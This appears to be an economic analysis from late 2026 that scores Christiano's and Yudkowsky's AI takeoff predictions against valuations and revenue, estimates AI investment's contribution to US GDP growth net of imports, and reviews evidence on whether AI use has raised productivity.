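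One reason is that demand for the fast memory that AI processors need has outrun supply. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, so Soto and colleagues use Korean export prices to track its cost. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) expect the prices of some data-centre inputs to keep rising for a time. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that these effects together have been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

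Soto and colleagues find that the cost per calculation on leading AI chips has fallen steeply in recent years. This cost can fall even when chip prices rise. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one but does five times as many calculations, the cost of each calculation falls by 60%.

AI developers face expensive inputs and falling prices for what they sell. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, it bought a lot of computing on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The price cuts are a small sign that competition is keeping developers' income below AI's value to users, as Yudkowsky thought it might, so revenue may understate how useful AI has become.

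### Valuations

Anthropic's initial public offering in November, which Landymore calls the biggest ever, raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had projected a $2 trillion valuation in August but lowered their expectations by October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). By 4 December the shares were trading 45% above the offering price, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualised revenue.

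OpenAI is still private. Fortune (2026) gave its last valuation in June as $852 billion, about 17 times its current annualised revenue. It has since struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. Among older listed companies, Nvidia was the first to reach a value of $5 trillion, in October 2025.

In the second 2021 conversation, among Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky's view implied AI companies would not be worth tens of trillions of dollars before the end, and that the steady rise in their valuations should already have surprised Yudkowsky. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $8 trillion. Adding Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would take the total well past $10 trillion, but those four would be worth trillions without AI.

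### Christiano's ten expectations in late 2026

Christiano gave no dates for most of his expectations, so "Not met" in this table means not met as of late 2026 and does not mean that a scenario has failed.

| No. | Expectation | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research | Google's entire capital budget is about $200 billion | Not met |
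| 2 | Demand drives up input prices "crazily" | Memory prices have surged, and computer prices are rising at 13.1% a year | Partly met |
| 3 | Semiconductor manufacturing expands massively | Nvidia's data-centre sales are about 25 times those of autumn 2021, but memory is scarce | Partly met |
| 4 | Valuations soar and finance a significant share of world output | Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, and four companies' capital expenditure is 0.6% of world output | Partly met |
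| 5 | Investment in AI and hardware research reaches trillions | About $730 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion since the start of 2024, much of it not research | Partly met |
| 6 | AI revenue reaches trillions | $118–138 billion a year at the two leading developers | Not met |
| 7 | Google and its peers make up 10–20% of the US economy | Worldwide sales of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 equal about 5% of US output | Not met |
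| 8 | Coding assistants start below $10 million a year and double yearly | One product passed $1 billion in 2025 | Not met (far too low) |
| 9 | Nvidia loses its markup | Its margins are still high | Not met |
| 10 | World output grows by 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Growth of a little over 3% | Too early |

None of the ten predictions has been fully met. The four partial successes all concern investment, and they resemble an early stage of the boom that Christiano described. The investment score depends on generous choices, because he was talking about research, and most of the $1.4 trillion was spent on buildings and machines that also serve ordinary customers. If only research spending counted, the total would not yet have reached even the cumulative trillions he predicted.

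His forecast for coding tools was too low by more than a factor of ten, which supports his broader argument but is evidence against his picture of smooth growth. One assistant went from public release to $1 billion a year in revenue in six months, which looks like the kind of jump he said would surprise him. But weaker assistants that were still useful had already been on sale for years.

The forecast about Nvidia's margin is the most clearly wrong. Wang and Chen still describe high margins in 2026 and "bottleneck rents", the profits a company earns by controlling something scarce. Christiano was right that computing would get cheaper, but it did so because chips improved, and Nvidia kept its margin.

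### What Yudkowsky's model nearly forbade

Yudkowsky said AI investment and revenue in the trillions were "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. AI revenue is roughly $125 billion, so the revenue part of his prediction has held, but revenue is still too low to distinguish his view from Christiano's.

The investment figures fit Yudkowsky's view less well. The four companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars in a single year. In 2021, just before giving his verdict, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether the trillions would be invested in the hope of future profit or because AI was already earning that much. Christiano answered that most would be invested in the hope of profit, though revenue would probably be in the trillions too. In 2026 the investment made in that hope has largely arrived, without the trillions in revenue.

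Yudkowsky counted spending of more than $50 billion on a particular AGI project as weak evidence in Christiano's favour. He would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a single plant of TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $70 billion, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If a whole AI company counts as one project, Anthropic has passed $50 billion, but its expenses include the cost of serving customers, so spending on AGI alone would be lower. Yudkowsky's threshold for stronger evidence, $10 trillion, is still more than ten times Anthropic's commitments.

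The sources of AI revenue fit parts of both accounts. Yudkowsky thought investment would rise quickly only if AI could earn huge profits that regulators could not block. If he had to bet on a big jump in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex. Coding did take off, and housing and medicine have contributed little to the boom. But he declined to forecast this, saying he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if lots of programmers adopted it within two. Cotra argued in the second conversation that lightly regulated software and hardware could produce huge gains by themselves, which is closer to what happened.

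Christiano said that slow growth in the AI industry or a sudden jump in investment to a trillion dollars would count against his view. Neither has happened. The leading developers' revenue has risen more than fivefold in a year, and capital expenditure has less than doubled each year. The investment record therefore favours Christiano, but only slightly, because Yudkowsky had come to allow for a trillion dollars of spending on AI research.

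### Whether the spending rests on hope

Sceptics object that most of this money is a bet on profits that may never come. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that investors were increasingly nervous about this bet before Anthropic's share sale. If the boom is a bubble, large investment is evidence of what investors believe about AI but very little evidence of what AI can do.

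Economists define a bubble more narrowly than a fast rise in prices. In the simplest version that Wang and Chen give:

price = fundamental value + bubble component

The fundamental value is what the expected future earnings are worth today, allowing for risk. The bubble component is the rest of the price, and it lasts only while buyers expect to resell for more. Nobody can observe the fundamental value directly. For Anthropic's $2.2 trillion valuation to equal 20 times its yearly profit, the company would need to make a profit of $110 billion a year, about 1.6 times its current annualised revenue. Whether that is a reasonable expectation depends on how long the growth lasts.

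The gap between spending and income is easier to measure. The four technology companies will have spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 through 2026. If they write it off evenly over five years, the cost is about $280 billion a year before electricity, staff or interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than half of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the same data centres also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software.

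Investors also fund some of the demand for computing. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion last quarter, more than its revenue, so outside funding pays for much of the computing it buys. Wang and Chen warn of circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. A chip or cloud company that does this can report real sales that would disappear if the funding stopped.

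The best reply is that revenue has grown much faster than investment. In the third quarter of 2025, the four companies spent about $23 on capital expenditure for every dollar of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, they spent about $8. Anthropic, one of the two leading developers, is also close to covering its costs with revenue from customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and it made an adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and a charitable donation programme.

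That reply has become weaker since September. OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, reportedly because its latest model disappointed users and customers are not spending more. The news helped push down AI shares on 4 December. Nvidia fell 8%, though a Senate hearing the day before had also hurt it, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12%. Two months of flat revenue at one company are not enough to show that demand has peaked, especially when customers can switch to Anthropic or Google.

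Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They considered the largest chip and infrastructure companies well supported by revenue, and worried more about private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. Their assessment seems about right, although Anthropic, one of those developers, has since published accounts that make it look financially stronger.

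A crash would not settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies around 2000, but the internet still became central to the economy. Christiano claims that AI becomes valuable before it becomes extremely powerful. The $118–138 billion of revenue is better evidence for this than the $730 billion of investment, because the claim depends on what customers are willing to pay.

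## How much AI spending has added to GDP growth

AI spending is large enough to affect US growth, but economists disagree about how much it adds. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that it contributed nothing in 2025, while the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributes about a third of growth to AI. Counting all business investment as AI spending and ignoring imports would attribute just over half of growth in the third quarter of 2026 to AI.

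These figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Much of the money buys imported chips and servers, which count toward the GDP of the countries that made them. Net of imports, AI spending has probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to annual US GDP growth.

### US growth in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, the growth a full year would bring at that quarter's pace. It first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised the figure to 4.3% on 25 November in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

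| Quarter | Before the latest revision | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | between 3.4% and 4.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The older figures for 2025 come from Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter*, and the newer ones come from *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). They differ because BEA revised five years of data in September (BEA, *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*). The range for the third quarter of 2025 is an inference. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) called 3.4% the fastest growth in a year, and the Chinese-language *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) called 4.3% the fastest since late 2023.

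The US economy grew by about 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026, a rate at which output doubles in 30 years. That is below the average of 3.1% since 1947 reported in James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026). A government shutdown took about a percentage point off growth in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartz (2026), so the underlying pace was slightly faster. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% growth for the last quarter of 2026, based on partial data.

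Investment grew much faster than the economy. On the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, computers and related equipment at 37.4% and software at 9.6%, according to Rainey. The second estimate put business investment at 16.1%. Business investment is roughly 14% of GDP, so growth of 16.1% adds about 2.2 percentage points to GDP growth, or just over half of the 4.3% total. But business investment also includes tractors, office blocks and drug research, so this contribution is not a measure of AI spending alone.

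Brown links the upward revision partly to the AI buildout. *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026) reports that the change to investment came largely from new data on software prices. If a company spent $100 on software last year and $110 this year, and prices rose by 6%, it bought about 4% more software. If statisticians then learn that prices rose by only 2%, the increase becomes about 8%, although the company's spending is the same. Across the whole economy, the revision also raised growth in money terms, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so lower measured prices explain only about a third of the revision to GDP.

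### How GDP treats an imported chip

GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports from investment. If $60 of every $100 spent on a data centre goes on imported chips and servers, each $100 adds $100 to investment but only $40 to GDP.

Subtracting imports from GDP only removes foreign goods that the investment figure should not have included. Imports do not shrink the economy, although news reports often call them a drag. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from the first estimate of third-quarter growth. If the chips had stayed in Asia, the economy would not have grown by 6.7%, because the investment in them would have disappeared too.

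Timing makes quarterly figures harder to interpret. For example, chips may arrive in one quarter, sit in a warehouse and go into the data centre in the next.

| Line in the accounts | Quarter when the chips arrive | Quarter when the data centre goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment | 0 | +$100 |
| Change in inventories | +$60 | −$60 |
| Imports | −$60 | 0 |
| GDP | 0 | +$40 |

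Someone who subtracted imports from investment but left out inventories would conclude that AI lowered GDP by $60 in one quarter and raised it by $100 in the next. The same error is possible for the third quarter of 2026, when some of the imported goods were probably AI hardware that nobody had installed yet. Imports took about 2.6 percentage points off growth that quarter, according to 牛, more than all business investment added. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes most of the rise in investment to inventories and equipment, and most of the rise in inventories to wholesalers and manufacturers.

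### The Federal Reserve staff estimate

Soto and colleagues made the most transparent attempt to separate AI's contribution. They add up investment in software, data-centre buildings, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. For each category, the calculation is approximately:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × percentage growth during the quarter

Multiplying by 4 converts a quarterly rate to an annual one, and the full formula adds a very small correction for compounding. If computers made up 1% of GDP and grew 8.3% in a quarter (an annual rate of 37.4%), they would contribute 0.01 × 4 × 8.3, or 0.33 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth.

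Soto and colleagues then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They multiply the trade effect by capital goods' share of US trade in capital and consumer goods, because some imported computers go to households. If the country imports $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, that share is 60%. Computer imports that took 0.5 points off growth would then count as taking off 0.3 points, reducing the 0.33-point contribution from computers to 0.03 points.

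They find that AI-related investment contributed "meaningfully" to growth from the start of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. Software and computers contributed most. The net effect varied a lot from quarter to quarter because sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment.

The method overcounts AI investment in some ways and undercounts it in others. It includes all software, even payroll systems that companies would have bought anyway, and it includes power equipment for ordinary factories. It leaves out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres. The trade adjustment may also be too small, since the imported share of data-centre computers is probably higher than the average for all goods. Another method is to extend the trend from before 2023 and count only the investment above it, but Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable as other things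 change.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Company accounts provide a rough check on estimates of AI's contribution to growth. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose by about $160 billion in 2025, or 0.5% of US GDP. If the whole increase went to American data centres and 60% of it paid for imports, it added 0.2 percentage points to growth. If imports were 90%, it added 0.05 points. The increase in 2026 is about $320 billion, which would add 1 point before subtracting imports, or 0.4 points if imports are 60%. These estimates leave out other companies' spending but include spending on warehouses and foreign sites.

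| Estimate | What it includes | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| All business investment, third quarter of 2026 | AI and non-AI investment, before imports | About 2.2 points, just over half |
| Four companies' extra spending, 2026 | Capital expenditure, before imports | About 1 point |
| The same, with 60% imports | Capital expenditure, net of imports | About 0.4 points |
| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | AI-related developments | About a third |
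| Soto and colleagues, 2025 to early 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers, net of trade | "Meaningful", but variable |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | Effect on US growth after imports | Zero |

*AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that gives Oxford Economics' figure. The Journal attributed AI's contribution to spending by technology companies, data-centre construction, and a rise in share prices that encouraged households to spend. With the economy growing a little over 2% a year, a third is about 0.7 percentage points. That is plausible for 2026 if it includes the effect of share prices, but looks high for investment alone.

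Goldman Sachs's estimate rests largely on imports. Wilkins explains in *You'll Snort-Laugh When You Learn How Much AI Actually Added* that when an American company buys chips from Taiwan, the money adds to Taiwan's economy. An estimate of exactly zero seems too low, because Americans construct the buildings and write much of the software. But 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points is close to zero for practical purposes, and BEA's latest revision to a single quarter's growth was several times larger.

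Expressing AI's contribution as a share of growth adds to the confusion. A contribution of 0.7 percentage points is a third of growth when the economy grows by 2.1%, but only a sixth when it grows by 4.3%. In the last quarter of 2025, when growth was 0.2%, the same contribution would have been 350% of growth. The share can therefore change greatly without any change in AI spending, so it is much safer to report the contribution in percentage points.

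### Housing and other construction

These accounting estimates show where growth appeared, but they don't measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because the workers and materials in a data centre might have gone into something else. An electrician who leaves a housing development for a data centre adds to data-centre construction but reduces housing construction. "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged," the JPMorgan Chase economist Michael Feroli said, according to PYMNTS.

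Home building is the sector most likely to have shrunk because of AI spending. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, and Rainey writes that data centres crowded it out. Hamilton and 牛 link weak housing to interest rates instead. The two explanations overlap, since an AI boom that raises demand and prices also gives the Federal Reserve a reason to keep rates high.

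Housing investment is roughly 4% of GDP, so a 3.3% fall takes only about 0.13 points off GDP growth. If housing investment would have grown by 5% without AI, AI displaced about 0.3 points of growth. That would cancel most of the import-adjusted contribution from the four companies' extra spending, so crowding out could bring a modest estimate close to Goldman Sachs's zero. The loss might be larger if AI also displaced other projects that compete for land, materials and builders.

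### Share prices and consumer spending

AI also affects growth through share prices, because people spend more when their shares rise in value. Suppose a rally in AI shares makes American households $5 trillion richer and they spend an extra three cents for each dollar of gains. Their spending would rise by $150 billion, or almost 0.5% of GDP, which is as much as the four companies' capital expenditure increased in 2025. Some of this would go on imports, so the effect on GDP would be smaller.

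Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, and 牛 reports that high-income households drove it, helped by earlier gains in share prices. Most of this spending should not be credited to AI. Brown's October report lists health care among the main sources of growth, and higher share prices lead few people to seek hospital care. The November revision lowered the figure for health care and raised those for medicines and petrol.

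The boost from share prices also fades quickly. Households that became $5 trillion richer last year must gain roughly another $5 trillion this year for AI to add the same amount to growth, and a fall in share prices would reduce growth. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending had already stalled in October, while the share of income that households saved rose from 3.6% to 4.1%.

### Chip exporters and the world economy

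The $60 that doesn't count toward American GDP in the example counts toward the GDP of other economies. Much of the supply of AI processors and memory chips comes from Asia, and workers in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. These economies can gain far more relative to their size than the United States. Taiwan's output is very roughly $1 trillion a year, so an extra $50 billion of production for AI would raise it by 5%. The same amount of extra production in the United States would raise American output by less than 0.2%.

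South Korea's annual growth rate was 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 on the first estimate, according to a headline alongside 每日经济新闻's *美国第三季度实际GDP年化季环比修正值为4.3%，预期3.5%，初值3.4%* (2026). That was above the 3% forecasters had expected but below the previous quarter's 3.7%. South Korea makes much of the world's supply of memory chips, so it should benefit from the AI boom, but the total also includes cars, ships and other goods and services.

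Real GDP understates South Korea's gain. If Samsung sells the same number of memory chips at twice the price, South Korea earns more and can buy more imports, but its output has not risen. The American buyer spends more and gets no extra computing power. Some of the rise in AI spending in 2026 is therefore a transfer of income from American technology companies to Asian manufacturers.

The import adjustment hardly matters for Christiano's benchmark, which uses world output, because every chip that one country imports is another country's export. The figure for world output is therefore closer to the full $100 than to $40. The four companies' extra $320 billion in 2026 is about 0.26% of world output at market exchange rates. Spending by Chinese companies and smaller American ones adds to that share, while higher chip prices and spending unrelated to AI reduce it. AI investment is probably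 adding a few tenths of a point to world growth, compared with the 16 extra points that a four-year doubling would require.

### Building data centres and using AI

Christiano's benchmark counts growth in all output, whatever the cause, so building data centres counts towards it. But construction alone could not meet the benchmark. To raise world growth from 3% to 19%, annual spending on data centres would have to rise by about $20 trillion in the first year, roughly 27 times what the four companies are spending in 2026, and by even more each year after that. By the fourth year, data centres would make up more than 40% of world output.

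Building the data centres would take workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, reducing its output. Extra spending can put idle workers and factories to use, but once they are busy, total output grows only if the world can produce more with what it has. For world output to double in four years, AI would therefore have to do a large part of the world's work, including much of the building of more data centres and factories.

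A building boom stops adding to growth once spending levels off and subtracts from it when spending falls, whereas gains from using AI can last. GDP figures do not separate the two. Gross output might show early signs of AI use because it includes sales from one business to another, such as an AI subscription that an insurer buys. Real gross output grew at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for GDP, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). In private services, gross output grew at a rate of 6.0%, compared with 2.5% for value added, which is output minus the goods and services that businesses use up in producing it. These gaps show that businesses bought more from one another without a matching rise in what they produced for final customers. Heavy buying of AI services would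 have this effect, but so would buying more of any other input.

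## Whether AI use has raised productivity

AI use has probably raised US productivity a little, but nobody has shown this conclusively. Output per hour has grown by more than 2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous twelve years. The pickup began before many people were using generative AI. Workers report that AI now saves about 2% of all working hours, but most executives say it has not yet changed productivity at their firms.

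### The pickup in US productivity growth

The main official measure of productivity covers private businesses outside farming. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that productivity in these businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change.

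One quarter is a poor guide to the trend, and this one accounted for half of the year's 2.4% growth. The bureau first estimated growth for the quarter at 3.6%, then raised the figure almost entirely because of the upward revision to output in November. The same revision lifted growth over the year to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported earlier in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

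| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Recent productivity growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s but about average for the period since the Second World War. It is slower than in the boom of 1995 to 2004, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. At 2.4% a year, output per hour takes 29 years to double.

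### Whether AI came too late to start it

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson (2026) finds that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He starts there because the pandemic distorted the earlier figures. When restaurants and hotels closed, for example, many workers whose hours add relatively little to measured output dropped out of the average, so productivity seemed to jump, then fell back when they returned.

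The pickup began in mid-2022, which makes it hard to credit to AI. AI investment was still small compared with the economy, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Syverson mentions another possible cause, which is that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. This can move people into more productive work. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that most of the pickup predates generative AI and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far.

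The official figures support them. They show productivity growing by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 and by 2.2% a year from mid-2022, which implies growth of about 2.5% a year between those two dates. The pandemic makes that last figure unreliable, but it suggests that growth was already fast before ChatGPT existed.

This argument only rules out AI as the original cause. The boost from job changes and new businesses may have faded since 2022 and been replaced by one from AI, and Syverson thinks AI could well be contributing now. If growth had stayed at 1.5% a year instead of rising to 2.2%, GDP per person would be about 7% lower after a decade, so it matters whether AI can sustain the faster pace.

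### The case that AI is already in the data

The economist Alex Imas reviews the evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), a post he updates as new studies appear. He originally wrote that gains from AI were not yet visible in national figures, but changed his mind in March 2026 because of large upward revisions to the productivity data.

Imas cites Erik Brynjolfsson, who had argued in the Financial Times a month earlier that the take-off was now visible. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade. Officials had just cut their count of American jobs by about 403,000, while output still appeared to be growing strongly. The cut was about 0.25% of all US jobs, so attributing the same output to fewer workers would alone raise measured productivity by roughly 0.25%.

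The other part of Brynjolfsson's argument has held up less well. He relied on GDP growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure is now 0.2%. A government shutdown explains only about one percentage point of that difference. But productivity growth still looked strong in March, when Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, checked new official data. It was 2.8% over the year and 2.5% a year over two years. Furman had doubted that AI's effect was visible in the national figures, and he now agreed with Brynjolfsson that it might be.

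Imas, Brynjolfsson and Furman show that productivity grew quickly, which Syverson and the Federal Reserve staff accept. The first three have less evidence that AI was the reason. Furman also relies on studies of individual businesses, because the national figures cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes.

Building data centres could also raise measured productivity even if nobody used AI at work. *Productivity Bite*, from the newsletter incprodmonitor, points out that this investment needs a lot of capital and relatively little labour. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output in 100 hours and then adds a data-centre industry that produces 3 units in 1 hour. Output per hour rises by about 2%, although it hasn't changed in the original economy.

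Total factor productivity is a better test because it removes the effect of extra equipment. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that this adjusted version grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. If that is right, almost none of the recent growth in output per hour came from better ways of working. However, the figure predates September's revisions to GDP, and a single year of this measure can be misleading. Syverson finds that over longer periods total factor productivity has followed the same pattern as labour productivity.

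Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers, which were common in offices well before they visibly raised productivity. San Francisco Fed researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), think the United States may be at the start of a similar productivity boom, though this would become clear only in retrospect. Current figures broadly fit the early phase of the productivity J-curve, but they also fit an economy in which AI never has much effect.

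### Comparing industries

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) tested this for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* They compared 2010 to 2019 with the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, and used a Census Bureau survey to measure how many firms in each industry used AI.

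Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

That result could be misleading, because industries such as software may have been improving quickly long before they adopted AI. Çakır Melek and Miller therefore also measured how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. AI use accounted for only 3% of the variation in those changes. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, even though manufacturers report using less AI.

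The gains were also concentrated. When Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from lowest to highest contribution and added up the contributions in that order, the total stayed negative until they had included about 64% of the economy. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. These four had also led in the 2010s, and their contributions nearly doubled on average.

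Syverson ran a similar comparison with data through 2025. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases in their contributions to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail had a large productivity gain despite using little AI. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice".

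Soto and colleagues divide industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three have been fairly steady over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of an AI effect.

Even if AI were raising productivity, these comparisons would miss some of the gains, because there are few industries to compare and an industry can benefit from AI that its suppliers use. Still, the evidence that AI-heavy industries have increased their productivity lead is weak, and most of it predates 2026.

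### Experiments with workers

The strongest evidence that AI raises productivity comes from studies of particular jobs, many of which Imas summarises. Customer-support staff at a large software company resolved about 14–15% more problems an hour when given an AI assistant, and less experienced staff improved by 30–35%. In three randomised trials covering nearly 5,000 programmers, those with an AI coding tool completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a shared program). The share of their builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra code was of lower quality.

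The newest trials that Imas describes are from early 2026. A Swedish trial assigned 105,934 women to breast-cancer screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 338 cancers with it and 262 without it. In Argentina, researchers gave 1,174 adults a business problem and gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant improved scores for everyone and closed about three-quarters of the score gap between people with more and less education.

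Other results are much less favourable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. AI made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. In another trial, 52 software engineers learned a new programming tool, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others.

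METR's study was small and used AI from early 2025. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so it is little guide to how much time programmers save today. But its finding that people can be badly wrong about whether AI has saved them time still matters, because national estimates depend on workers' own reports.

Experiments also tend to choose tasks that suit AI and to train people to use it. Rinehart (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that results can stagnate or get worse when a task is beyond the AI's abilities. In a five-month experiment with 640 small businesses in Kenya, an AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15%, while weaker ones did 8–10% worse.

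### How many people use AI at work

Estimates of AI use for almost the same months range from 18% to 78%. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several surveys and found that the estimates depend heavily on what each survey counts.

| Survey, around the end of 2025 | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
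| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms that use generative AI, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms that use any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Weighting by employment gives large firms more influence. If one company with 900 staff uses AI and nine shops with ten staff each do not, the adoption rate is 10% unweighted and 91% weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the weighted Census figure. It also found that employees may use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that a firm may adopt it without all its employees using it.

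None of these rates measures how much work people do with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite one email counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that the share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of them. The share is at least half for less than 3% of job tasks.

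### From a faster task to national productivity

A large productivity gain on one task can save a company little time overall. A programmer who spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code might use AI to write 50% more code an hour. The same amount of code then takes 8 hours, which saves 4 hours, or 10% of the week. If one in five people at the company saves that much and the rest save nothing, the company saves 2% of its working time. The effect on output then depends on what people do with the saved time.

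The same calculation is possible for the whole United States:

gain in output per hour = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × hours saved per hour of use × share of saved time that becomes extra output

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* supplies most of the inputs. It uses data from the Real-Time Population Survey, which is nationally representative of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for work. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, generative AI took up 5.3% of working hours and saved 2.1%. The middle two figures in the table are calculated from these totals, assuming that AI users work average hours. The last figure is an assumption, because the survey does not measure what happens to the saved time.

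| Step | Figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | 40.5% of workers |
| Share of their hours spent using it | 13% | 5.3% of all hours |
| Hours saved for each hour of use | 0.4 | 2.1% of all hours |
| Share of saved time that becomes extra output | 50% (assumed) | about 1% more output per hour |

AI that makes people about 40% more productive while they are using it might raise national productivity by 1%. The national effect is so much smaller mainly because most people don't use AI for work, and those who do spend only about five hours of a 40-hour week using it.

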